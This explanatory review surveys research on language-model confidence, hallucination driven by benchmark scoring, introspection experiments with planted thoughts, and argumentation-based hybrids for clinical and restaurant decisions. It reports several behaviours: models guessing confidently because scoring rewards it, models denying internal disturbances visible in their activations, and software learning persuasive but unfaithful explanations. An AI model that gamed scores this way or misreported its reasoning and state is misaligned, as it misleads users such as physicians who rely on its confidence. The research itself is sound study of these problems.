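Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64.0% against 40.2%), but the wording was still a weak guide to correctness, with an AUROC of 0.56, close to Model A's 0.5.

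The study's conditions favoured blunt answers, because the researchers asked for concise replies and set reasoning to its lowest level or turned it off. Fourteen of the questions also referred to answer options that the models could not see, so some mistakes on "full" questions were partly due to the missing options. The leading models of late 2026 may do better, especially when asked for their confidence. The study still describes a common situation, in which a user types an incomplete question and receives a plain statement in reply.

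### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this to how developers test models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it gets 8 more right and 32 wrong on average.

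| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it answers "I don't know" 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 60 |
| 1 | 36 | 60 |
| 3 | −28 | 60 |

On an ordinary benchmark, a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for abstaining.

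They propose telling the model, in each question's instructions, to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and one of 90% a penalty of 9. For 75%, the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake).

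Stating the threshold also lets an evaluator test whether a model adapts to it. A physician choosing a dose might want an answer only if the model is more than 90% confident, whereas a researcher looking for ideas might accept 30%. The evaluator can run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. This tests how the model uses its confidence without requiring it to state a number.

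Some mistakes originate in the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues show formally that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising which statements are valid. The clearest examples are mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

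The mathematics proves that guessing maximises such a score, but not that the pursuit of scores is the main reason models guess. Steyvers and Peters suggest another cause, which is that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident-sounding ones, a preference that new scoring rules would not change. The results of Sadi and colleagues fit either explanation. The models did not try to answer a third of the shortened questions, which shows that the tendency to guess can be overcome, whatever its cause.

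### How people read a model's confidence

Users can misread a model's confidence even when that confidence is well judged. According to Steyvers and Peters, users tend to take longer answers as more confident, even when the model's internal confidence has not changed. People without expertise in a subject are probably more prone to this mistake, because they are worse at judging how much someone else knows. The words used to express uncertainty seem to be a smaller problem, since recent models translate words such as "likely" into probabilities much as people do on average.

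*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* describes an "illusion of confidence" in AI systems that depends on how accurate people already believe a system to be and how quickly it decides. A chatbot that answers a hard question in two seconds may therefore seem confident whatever its token probabilities are. One of the experiments suggests that telling people how accurate the system is overall is a simple remedy.

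Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that high confidence ratings often raise people's trust in an AI system even when its information is wrong. They argue that measures of how well the system's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones should help people decide when to accept its advice.

### What discrimination adds to a joint decision

Suppose the physician is right 70% of the time on her own. With Model A, her best option is to follow every answer, which gives her 80 right out of 100. With Model B, she should follow the 80 high-confidence answers, of which 75 are right, and use her own judgement in the other 20 cases. If she is right in 14 of those, she gets 89 right in total.

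A less accurate model could help her even more. Model C, for example, might be right only 70 times but always give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. She would then follow the 70 right answers and judge the other 30 cases herself, getting 21 of them right, for a total of 91. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario, because the model with the lower benchmark score leads to better decisions.

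Under their theory, she should also follow the AI whenever its chance of being right, given the confidence it reports, is higher than her own. To do that, she must know how often the AI has been right when it reported 90% confidence, and judge her own chances correctly. The gain shrinks if both find the same cases hard. If she were right in only 40% of Model B's 20 doubtful cases, the total would fall to 83. Discrimination adds nothing for someone who does little better than guess, because the best policy is then always to follow the AI.

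Li and Steyvers tested the theory on 110 people. Participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and chose the most common colour. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer. Each participant worked with one of five assistants designed to differ in accuracy and discrimination.

| AI accuracy | AI discrimination (AUROC) | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
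|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The assistant in the last row was no more accurate than people working alone, yet it helped them significantly more than the assistants in the first three rows did. This is good evidence that confidence can matter as much as accuracy. However, the largest gains came from assistants whose confidence was almost perfect. The language models that Steyvers and Peters describe scored 0.778 and 0.83, which puts them between the second and third rows. In those rows, people did only two to six points better than with an assistant whose confidence was uninformative.

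Participants also saw the correct answer after each of the 100 animations, while few of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' review gave such feedback. A physician who finds out months later, or never, whether a warning was justified would find it harder to learn how reliable the software's confidence is.

### Self-correction

A model that can identify its doubtful answers can also retry them. If Model B redoes the 20 answers it rated at 50%, of which 5 were right, its score improves if more than a quarter of the second attempts are right. Model A can't tell which answers to retry, so it would have to redo all 100, and would improve only if its second attempts were better overall than its first.

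Early results were discouraging. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois asked models to review and revise their reasoning without telling them whether it was right, and accuracy tended to fall. They also pointed out that in some earlier studies that reported success, the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

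Reasoning models have changed this, partly by checking their work while producing the first answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model it had rewarded for correct answers began to recheck its own steps without being shown examples of doing so. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten separate trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and answered 2 or 3 each time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word, checked each letter and found one. R1 avoided the mistake rather than correcting it, but the user still gets the right answer.

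Asking a model to reconsider can now also help. The question "Are you sure?" helped the small model Qwen3-4B when it had room to reason. Judging its own work may still be harder for a model than checking a sum. In Epoch's tests of November 2026, models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

### Introspection and planted thoughts

A model might report low confidence in its answer to a question about an obscure chief simply because such questions look hard, which anyone could judge from the text. Introspection, as researchers mean it here, requires a report that depends on the model's internal state. To test for it, they need an internal state that the text does not reveal.

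Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created such states in Anthropic's Claude models, in experiments from 2025:

1. He recorded a model's internal activity in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. The remainder served as a pattern for "bread".
2. He explained to the model that researchers might plant a thought in its network, and asked whether it detected one.
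3. In some trials, he added the pattern to the model's activity while it answered.
4. He counted a success only if the answer was coherent, reported a planted thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the pattern had the best strength and location. In 100 trials without a planted thought, it never reported one. To check whether the patterns simply made the model say yes, Lindsey planted them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Random patterns had to be stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 in 100. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

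In another experiment, on intentions, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked Claude about it. Claude normally called the word an accident, but if Lindsey had also planted the pattern for bread in its earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its past internal states as well as on the text. The result also shows how easily such a report can be wrong, because Claude had not chosen the word in either case.

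Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail and that their descriptions of what a planted thought feels like may be invented. His experiments also do not show directly that a model forms a representation of its own state rather than reacting to it. Much of the later research is about this distinction.

### Detecting that something is wrong

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the most favourable location, Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, with no false alarms in a small number of control trials. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any location, and 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect a disturbance without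 identifying it, and then fill in a likely word.

Some of the detections are doubtful too. In one setting, a planted pattern led Qwen to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Qwen reported planted thoughts more often than that in the same setting, so an effect remains after the comparison, but it is smaller than the raw figures.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether the models detect interference with their internal activity at all. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept. Four open models often reported the concept as a planted thought, even when instructed to distinguish the prompt's influence from interference. The models may therefore be responding to anything unusual. The researchers compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes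 a threshold, which could be very accurate without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

Evidence from inside the networks supports both sides. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of planted thoughts in Gemma 3 27B to two stages. "Evidence carrier" features respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off later features that otherwise produce the answer "no". This resembles an alarm, although a more complicated one than a single threshold. Before its later training, the model lacked this ability and reported planted thoughts about 40% of the time whether or not there were any. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) goes further and interprets its findings as a functional form of metacognition, in which the network processes information about its internal state and controls whether to report it.

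Detecting a problem could be enough for some purposes. If the physician's software can detect that its processing is abnormal, it can refer the case to her without identifying the cause. It would need to identify the cause to explain the decision, which is the task these models do worst.

A model that warns of disturbances must also avoid raising too many false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that suppressing the internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection of disturbances from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. If 10 of 1,000 decisions involved a real disturbance, the altered model would catch about six of them and raise about 72 false alarms, so the physician would find a real problem in roughly one alarm out of twelve.

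### Signals that never reach the answer

Several 2026 studies found that a model's answers can fail to reflect its internal information, a mismatch that also appears in token probabilities. In *Latent Introspection*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers denied that a concept had been planted, while its internal activity showed clear signs of one. Adding accurate information about how AI introspection works to the prompt raised the model's sensitivity to planted concepts from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), one model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence in that answer distinguished real interventions from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647.

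The most recent result, from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), is more negative. Researchers planted a state representing pain in a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. After training, the model could name the state without error. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. A hospital therefore can't treat a model's report that nothing is wrong as evidence that all is well.

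Planted patterns also don't occur in normal use, so researchers have looked for introspection without them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In one study it describes, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

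*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, proposes that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same resources or fewer. The hospital could adapt this standard to mistakes by giving a second model the same patient records and the first model's answers, and asking it which answers are wrong. If the second model identifies the mistakes just as well as the first, the physician learns nothing from the first model's confidence that she could not get from an outside check.

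## Whether the four requirements fit together in one design

Suppose the physician's software estimates only a 60% probability that a patient needs a steroid warning. That figure is more useful to her if the software also shows the source of the uncertainty. If the uncertainty comes from a two-year-old blood sugar reading, she can order a new test. If it comes from whether she counts ten days as a "short" course, she can clarify that in one sentence, provided the software can use her answer.

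The requirements depend on one another in other ways too. A person can correct a reason only if the system shows it. The program that checked X-rays for Covid showed its reasons but could not use the radiologist's objections. Language models accept any objection, but the reason they state may not have produced the answer, so the person may be correcting a reason the model didn't use. A system must detect its doubt before it can report it, but detection doesn't guarantee an accurate report. Some models denied disturbances that were visible in their internal activity. Taking advice also makes self-reflection more necessary, because each new rule can conflict with an old one.

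### Where the requirements conflict

Training software to give explanations that physicians accept can make its explanations easier to follow but less faithful to the real reasons for its output. Suppose the software warns about a patient mainly because he weighs about as much as earlier patients who had problems. Physicians find this reason odd and accept it half the time, but they accept "He has diabetes, and steroids raise blood sugar" nine times out of ten. If the developer trains the software this way, it will learn to give the diabetes explanation for every warning, including those based mainly on the patient's weight.

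Openness to advice conflicts with firm limits. Suppose the physician tells the software never to warn her about steroid courses shorter than a week. If it follows the latest advice, it omits the warning that the hospital requires for patients with a recent emergency. If it rejects all advice about steroids, she cannot correct its warnings about them. The software has to rank the hospital's rule against her advice, but it cannot determine from their wording which has more authority.

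Keeping a conversation smooth conflicts with being frank about uncertainty. Between two appointments, the physician asks whether a man can start prednisone tonight. "Yes, five days is fine" is quick to read. A franker reply would add that the software's confidence is 70%, that it found no recent kidney results and that its answer assumes the nurse still visits. She will soon stop reading such details if they come with all 40 answers she gets in a day, but without them she will take a 70% answer as settled. The software could mention a doubt only when it might change what she does, but it would then need a way to identify those doubts.

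### Argumentation as a common foundation

Dietz and colleagues propose argumentation as a single logic for all four requirements. They want it to do for human-centric AI what classical logic does for computer science. AI researchers have invented many special logics for nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact, such as McCarthy's missing oar, can cancel a conclusion. Dietz and colleagues cite work showing that argumentation can reformulate most of these logics, and even classical logic as a limiting case. Their paper is a position paper and reports no experiments.

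The proposal uses a few terms in a technical sense:

- Argument: a link from premises to a position, such as "the restaurant is expensive, so don't go".
- Attack: two arguments attack each other if their positions cannot both hold.
- Priority: a ranking of one argument above another, which may depend on the circumstances.
- Defence: an argument can defend against an argument that it conflicts with, unless it ranks lower.
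- Acceptable set: a set of arguments in which no member attacks another, and which contains a defence against every argument that attacks a member.

A conclusion is plausible if an acceptable set supports it. A plausible conclusion is definite if no acceptable set supports a contrary conclusion. If two contrary conclusions are both plausible, the result is a dilemma.

### A restaurant, worked through

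One of the examples in the paper is an assistant that reads restaurant reviews for a user who prefers to avoid expensive places but likes good food. Here it considers a restaurant with an average score of 3.9 out of 5, which this user regards as middling. (The score, the reviews and the later advice are invented.)

| Argument | Premise | Position |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | The score is middling | Go |
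| a2 | The score is middling | Don't go |
| a3 | A reviewer calls the restaurant expensive | Don't go |
| a4 | A reviewer praises the food | Go |

The user says they prefer a3 to a1 and a4 to a2, but doesn't state a preference between a3 and a4. The assistant finds the arguments one review at a time.

| What the assistant knows | Acceptable sets for going | Acceptable sets against going | Result |
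|---|---|---|---|
| The score | {a1} | {a2} | Dilemma |
| Also the review about the price | None | {a2}, {a3}, {a2, a3} | Don't go |
| Also the review about the food | {a4}, {a1, a4} | {a3}, {a2, a3} | Dilemma |
| Also that food outranks price tonight | {a4}, {a1, a4} | None | Go |

After the first review, the assistant reaches a definite conclusion. It can explain that it advises against the restaurant because a reviewer calls it expensive, and that the middling score is a reason to go but matters less to this user than the price. Because the explanation includes the reason to go, it also answers the question "why not go?".

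After the second review, a1 still cannot defend against a3 on its own, but a4 can, so a1 becomes acceptable together with a4. The user then advises the assistant, "When we're celebrating, good food matters more than price." Tonight is her parents' anniversary, so a4 now outranks a3, and the assistant recommends going. All four arguments remain unchanged. On an ordinary evening the advice does not apply, and the same restaurant still produces a dilemma. The assistant can then show her both sides or ask which matters more to her.

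Dietz and colleagues apply the same scheme to medical diagnosis, where leaving a dilemma open is often the right result because several diseases may fit a patient's first symptoms. Further findings give reasons to rank one diagnosis above another, and a strong reason to exclude a disease overrides the rest. A junior doctor can see which diagnoses are still plausible and choose the next test accordingly. The rankings are arguments too, so an experienced colleague can dispute them. Early expert systems, by contrast, had to define each disease by strict rules that never contradicted each other, which was very hard to do for every context.

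In principle, this one mechanism serves all four requirements. The acceptable set is the explanation, advice adds an argument or a ranking, the premises are in words the user understands, and the system can recognize from a dilemma that it has no sufficient basis for a decision. But a dilemma does not show how uncertain the system is. In the example, one reviewer who calls the restaurant expensive counts as much as 30 would, even if that reviewer has confused it with the place next door.

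### What happens to the conflicts

The restaurant assistant is less able to give a persuasive but false reason, because the arguments it displays are the ones that determined its advice. It can still mislead the user with a false premise or by showing her only some of the arguments.

A hospital can set firm limits by ranking its own arguments above the physician's. Dietz and colleagues want systems to weigh a user's preferences against social norms, expert knowledge and the law, but the logic does not determine the ranking, so someone has to supply it. They also consider ethical guidelines strong but never absolute, since real moral dilemmas occur. They propose that experts set broad principles and that people then coach the system's ethics through its mistakes. This suits a system that has to learn when to keep a secret, but a hospital that wants no exceptions to a warning needs a rule that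 coaching cannot change. Where people disagree about principles, Dietz and colleagues expect argumentation to show which premises are in dispute, even if it cannot resolve the disagreement.

Smooth conversation and frankness still conflict. The logic identifies a dilemma, but a designer has to decide whether a busy physician needs to hear about it.

### Whether people reason this way

The proposal assumes that human reasoning is argumentative, so people will easily understand a machine that argues. Dietz and colleagues rely on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who concluded in 2011 that people reason through arguments to defend their positions. This theory is awkward support for the design, because if people mostly argue for what they already believe, a machine that reasons as they do will be good at persuasion. Michael supports machine coaching with Mercier's finding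 that people judge others' arguments more carefully than their own. That finding is more helpful, but it does not show that people reach their own decisions by weighing arguments. The shoppers who chose stockings by position, for example, gave reasons that had not produced their choice.

In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) tested whether people judge a given set of arguments as a formal procedure would. They asked 61 students to imagine looking for treasure on an island where some inhabitants lie. In one case, Greg says that Hans is untrustworthy, Hans says that Irina is untrustworthy, and Irina says that there is treasure near the northern tip.

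One standard procedure, called grounded semantics, starts with no accepted arguments and repeats a single step:

E₀ = ∅, Eₖ₊₁ = all arguments that Eₖ defends

In this version, a set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. Nobody attacks Greg's argument, so the procedure accepts it in the first round. Greg's argument defeats Hans's, the only one attacking Irina's, so the procedure accepts Irina's in the second round and then stops. Any argument it can neither accept nor defeat stays undecided. In the restaurant dilemma, it would leave all four arguments undecided, whereas Dietz and colleagues count both going and staying away as plausible.

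The students judged 60 arguments in 12 such puzzles, discussed them in small groups and then gave their final answers. Grounded semantics and a more complicated procedure called CF2 each matched 75% of these answers. Four other procedures matched between 63% and 68%, and chance would give 33%. The score for grounded semantics is weaker evidence of how students reason because it left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" every time would have matched it 80% of the time. Of the 49 students whose answers were mostly coherent, 22 used a similarly cautious strategy and 27 used a more demanding one that CF2 predicted better.

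The students also saw a diagram of which arguments attacked which, so the study shows how people judge arguments that someone has already set out for them. Even then, no single procedure matched everyone's judgements. Cramer and van der Torre (2019) later designed another, in *SCF2*, because no existing procedure satisfied both of the principles they considered rational. A designer who picks one procedure should therefore expect some of its results to look wrong to reasonable users. Human-centric AI needs to assume only that people can follow and criticise arguments, however they think when alone, which is a weaker assumption than the one Dietz and colleagues make.

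### From ordinary text to arguments

A person or a program has to find the arguments. For example, the review "The fish was superb, but we won't be back" contains an argument for the restaurant and implies a stronger one against it without saying what that is. A program has to recognise both, connect them to the right positions and work out which ranks higher.

Researchers used to build such programs by hand for each subject. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can now extract arguments from almost any text after seeing a few examples. It also reports that models do well on the separate steps of preparing an argumentative essay but worse when they carry out all the steps in sequence, because later steps build on earlier errors. A formal procedure cannot repair these errors, because it will draw a valid conclusion even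 from an argument that the reviewer never made.

### Many arguments

Thirty arguments form more than a billion possible sets, so a program cannot simply check each one. Grounded semantics avoids this by accepting arguments in rounds. Every round before the last accepts at least one more argument, so it needs no more than about 30 rounds. Michael reports a theorem that his version of argumentation, which uses grounded semantics, can compute its conclusions efficiently as the number of rules grows. But grounded semantics gives only one cautious answer, while the approach of Dietz and colleagues would show several defensible ones.

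Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that the search can become very complex, because the system must choose where to start, which counterarguments to consider and how to answer them. They hope to guide it with shortcuts that people use. These save time, but a system that stops searching too early may miss the decisive objection and so present a conclusion as definite when it is only plausible.

Large frameworks are also hard to understand. Even an expert would need software to work out what a new ranking changes for other patients, just as they would with thousands of coached rules. A diagram of the whole framework would not help much.

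### The network underneath

Arguments need premises, and in many systems a neural network supplies them. Dietz and colleagues give the example of a system that classifies a brain scan as mild cognitive impairment because one brain structure is small. People seldom ask the system to explain "small" further, and if they do, it can give a threshold. A radiologist can check this premise by measuring the structure's volume again, but if the premise is "the tissue looks abnormal", the radiologist can't check what the network treats as abnormal. As with the phone assistant, the readable layer explains only the steps that follow the network's judgement.

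Kakas (2025), who also co-wrote the argumentation proposal with two others, makes the stronger claim in *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI* that AI can be compatible with people only if a neural network's intelligence can be represented as reasoning at the human level, much as the mind represents at a higher level what the brain does. This is a requirement, and it does not show that such a representation exists for any particular network. Arguments that merely reproduce a network's outputs would still face Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another. Arguments faithfully explain a step only if the system uses them to carry out that step.

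### Language models that supply the arguments

Vasileiou and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the arguments determine the final output. A language model writes the arguments, each with a pointer to its source text, and a formal procedure computes which ones to accept. When a person changes an argument, the procedure recalculates everything that depends on it. In their example, a system recommends a drug because it treats a condition that fits the patient's symptoms. If the physician adds that this patient has a contraindication, the recommendation may switch to an alternative.

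Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built an early version. A language model writes an argument for a claim and one against it, sometimes adds arguments about those arguments, and rates the strength of each between 0 and 1. Let S be the combined strength of the supporting arguments and A that of the attacking ones. If the claim has a starting score of b, its final score is

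b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least A

b − b(A − S) if A is greater

and the system accepts the claim if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the claim is that a patient needs a steroid warning, with b = 0.5. The model rates the argument that steroids raise blood sugar at 0.8, and the argument that a nurse checks him daily at 0.9. The score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so there is no warning. The physician knows that the nurse does not work at weekends and lowers the second rating to 0.6. The score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the software warns.

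Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening an argument in favour of a claim can never lower the claim's score. A chat window offers no such guarantee. In one of their cases, a user who spotted a fallacy lowered an attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed a wrong verdict into a right one. The same freedom allows a user to adjust the numbers until the answer suits her. And since the language model sets the strengths, nobody can say why the nurse's visits deserved 0.9 in the first place. (An interactive version, which Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) describe in *ArgLLM-App*, lets users make such changes themselves.)

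### How accurate the hybrids are

With 2024 models, this method was about as accurate as a language model that wrote out its reasoning. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) ran a harder test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. The systems had to predict 2,186 outcomes, such as which side won or how a court ruled, from the texts of debates.

| Method | Correct |
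|---|---|
| The 2024 method, one level of arguments | 65.7% |
| Language model alone | 74.4% |
| Separate model that only scores possible answers | 77.0% |
| New hybrid, two levels of arguments | 78.4% |

The new hybrid writes its arguments from the viewpoints of the people who spoke in the debate. It uses the scoring model's answer as its starting score, b, and got about 31 more of the 2,186 cases right than that model did. When Han and colleagues started it from a neutral 0.5 instead, its accuracy fell to 74.7%, almost the same as the language model alone. Much of its advantage therefore comes from a starting score that the arguments don't explain. Where the scoring model was already at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

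One comparison does favour the formal procedure. When DeepSeek received the same arguments, strengths and starting score and made the decision itself, it was right only 75.1% of the time, less often than the formal calculation. However, DeepSeek ran without extended reasoning in these tests, and a model that reasons at length might close the gap or do better without any framework.

At checking facts against documents, an earlier hybrid called ArgRAG did worse than a language model given the same documents in all six comparisons. At the widest gap, it scored 62.3% to the language model's 78.0%. Han and colleagues had more success with a design that reverses the roles. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the article below said that vomiting had torn the oesophagus. The system rated the article as more credible, so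 the article's argument defeated the headline's and was accepted under grounded semantics. The language model, which had answered yes when given only the documents, now answered no.

When Han and colleagues used this method only when the procedure rejected some evidence, it beat the language model with documents in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. But here the language model gives the final answer. It is told which evidence the procedure accepts but can still ignore it, so the accepted arguments no longer guarantee a faithful explanation.

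### A correction that carries over

Most of these hybrids build new arguments for every case, so a correction made for one patient doesn't carry over to the next. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system designed to make corrections last. ArgEval uses a language model to read treatment guidelines and write general arguments for and against each treatment, along with the conditions under which each applies. For a new patient, it removes the arguments whose conditions are not met and calculates a score from the rest.

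ArgEval was tested on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, with 360 invented patients and nine treatments. An oncologist helped write the rules that determined the right recommendation for each of the 3,240 patient-treatment combinations. With the language model gpt-oss-20b, versions of ArgEval matched between 44% and 85% of these recommendations, compared with 88% for the model alone. With Qwen3-30B, the best version matched 88%, slightly above the 86% for that model alone. Small design choices made a large difference because a weakness in the general arguments affects every patient.

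The researchers then used one patient's case to correct a version that had reached 80% agreement. It had ranked a high dose of radiotherapy too highly for this patient, so they adjusted the strengths of the arguments about that dose. It had also recommended surgery. It contained the reasons against operating but did not infer that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain, so the researchers clarified two descriptions. Agreement across all the patients rose to 88%, or about 250 more correct recommendations.

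This is the best evidence here that explainability and advice-taking can work together, because the researchers found the faults by reading the arguments, and the repair helped with other patients too. But they knew the system thoroughly and chose which version to correct. The right answers also came from rules about a handful of facts, so a correction for one invented patient was likely to fit many others, whereas real patients differ in more ways. After the correction, the system was about as accurate as gpt-oss-20b alone, though people could inspect its arguments and it needed far less computing.

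### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A language model does everything | Accepts any wording and needs no framework | Its reasons may not be the real ones, and corrections and limits may not hold |
| Experts write the arguments and a formal procedure decides | People can inspect every argument and change one at a time | Takes long to build and covers only what experts can put into words |
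| A language model writes the arguments and a formal procedure decides | A faithful account of the last step, with corrections that have a predictable direction | The arguments and their strengths come from an opaque model, and accuracy is sometimes lower |
| A formal procedure marks the evidence and a language model decides | Somewhat better fact-checking in the tests by Han and colleagues | The model can ignore the marks |

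For the clinic, combining several methods seems more sensible than relying on one. The hospital's compulsory warnings can be fixed rules that neither the physician nor the language model can change. Formal arguments suit decisions where a few identifiable considerations conflict and the physician's advice should stay in effect. A language model can handle the conversation and propose arguments, as long as someone checks them against their sources. For open-ended questions, such as what might be causing a strange set of symptoms, the language model alone may well be better, because any list of arguments written in advance will be incomplete.

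Designers using this arrangement would still have to resolve the conflict between smoothness and frankness, and no one has tested with physicians whether the rest of it works. Freedman and colleagues and Dejl and colleagues both leave user studies to future work. Vasileiou and colleagues list what such studies should measure, including whether people can find and fix a mistaken argument, whether joint decisions contain fewer errors, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than working without the system. Checking could easily take longer for routine prescriptions. With ten speakers, the debate method of Han and colleagues produces 30 arguments about a single claim, and a physician who needs two minutes to decide on a prescription has no time to read them.
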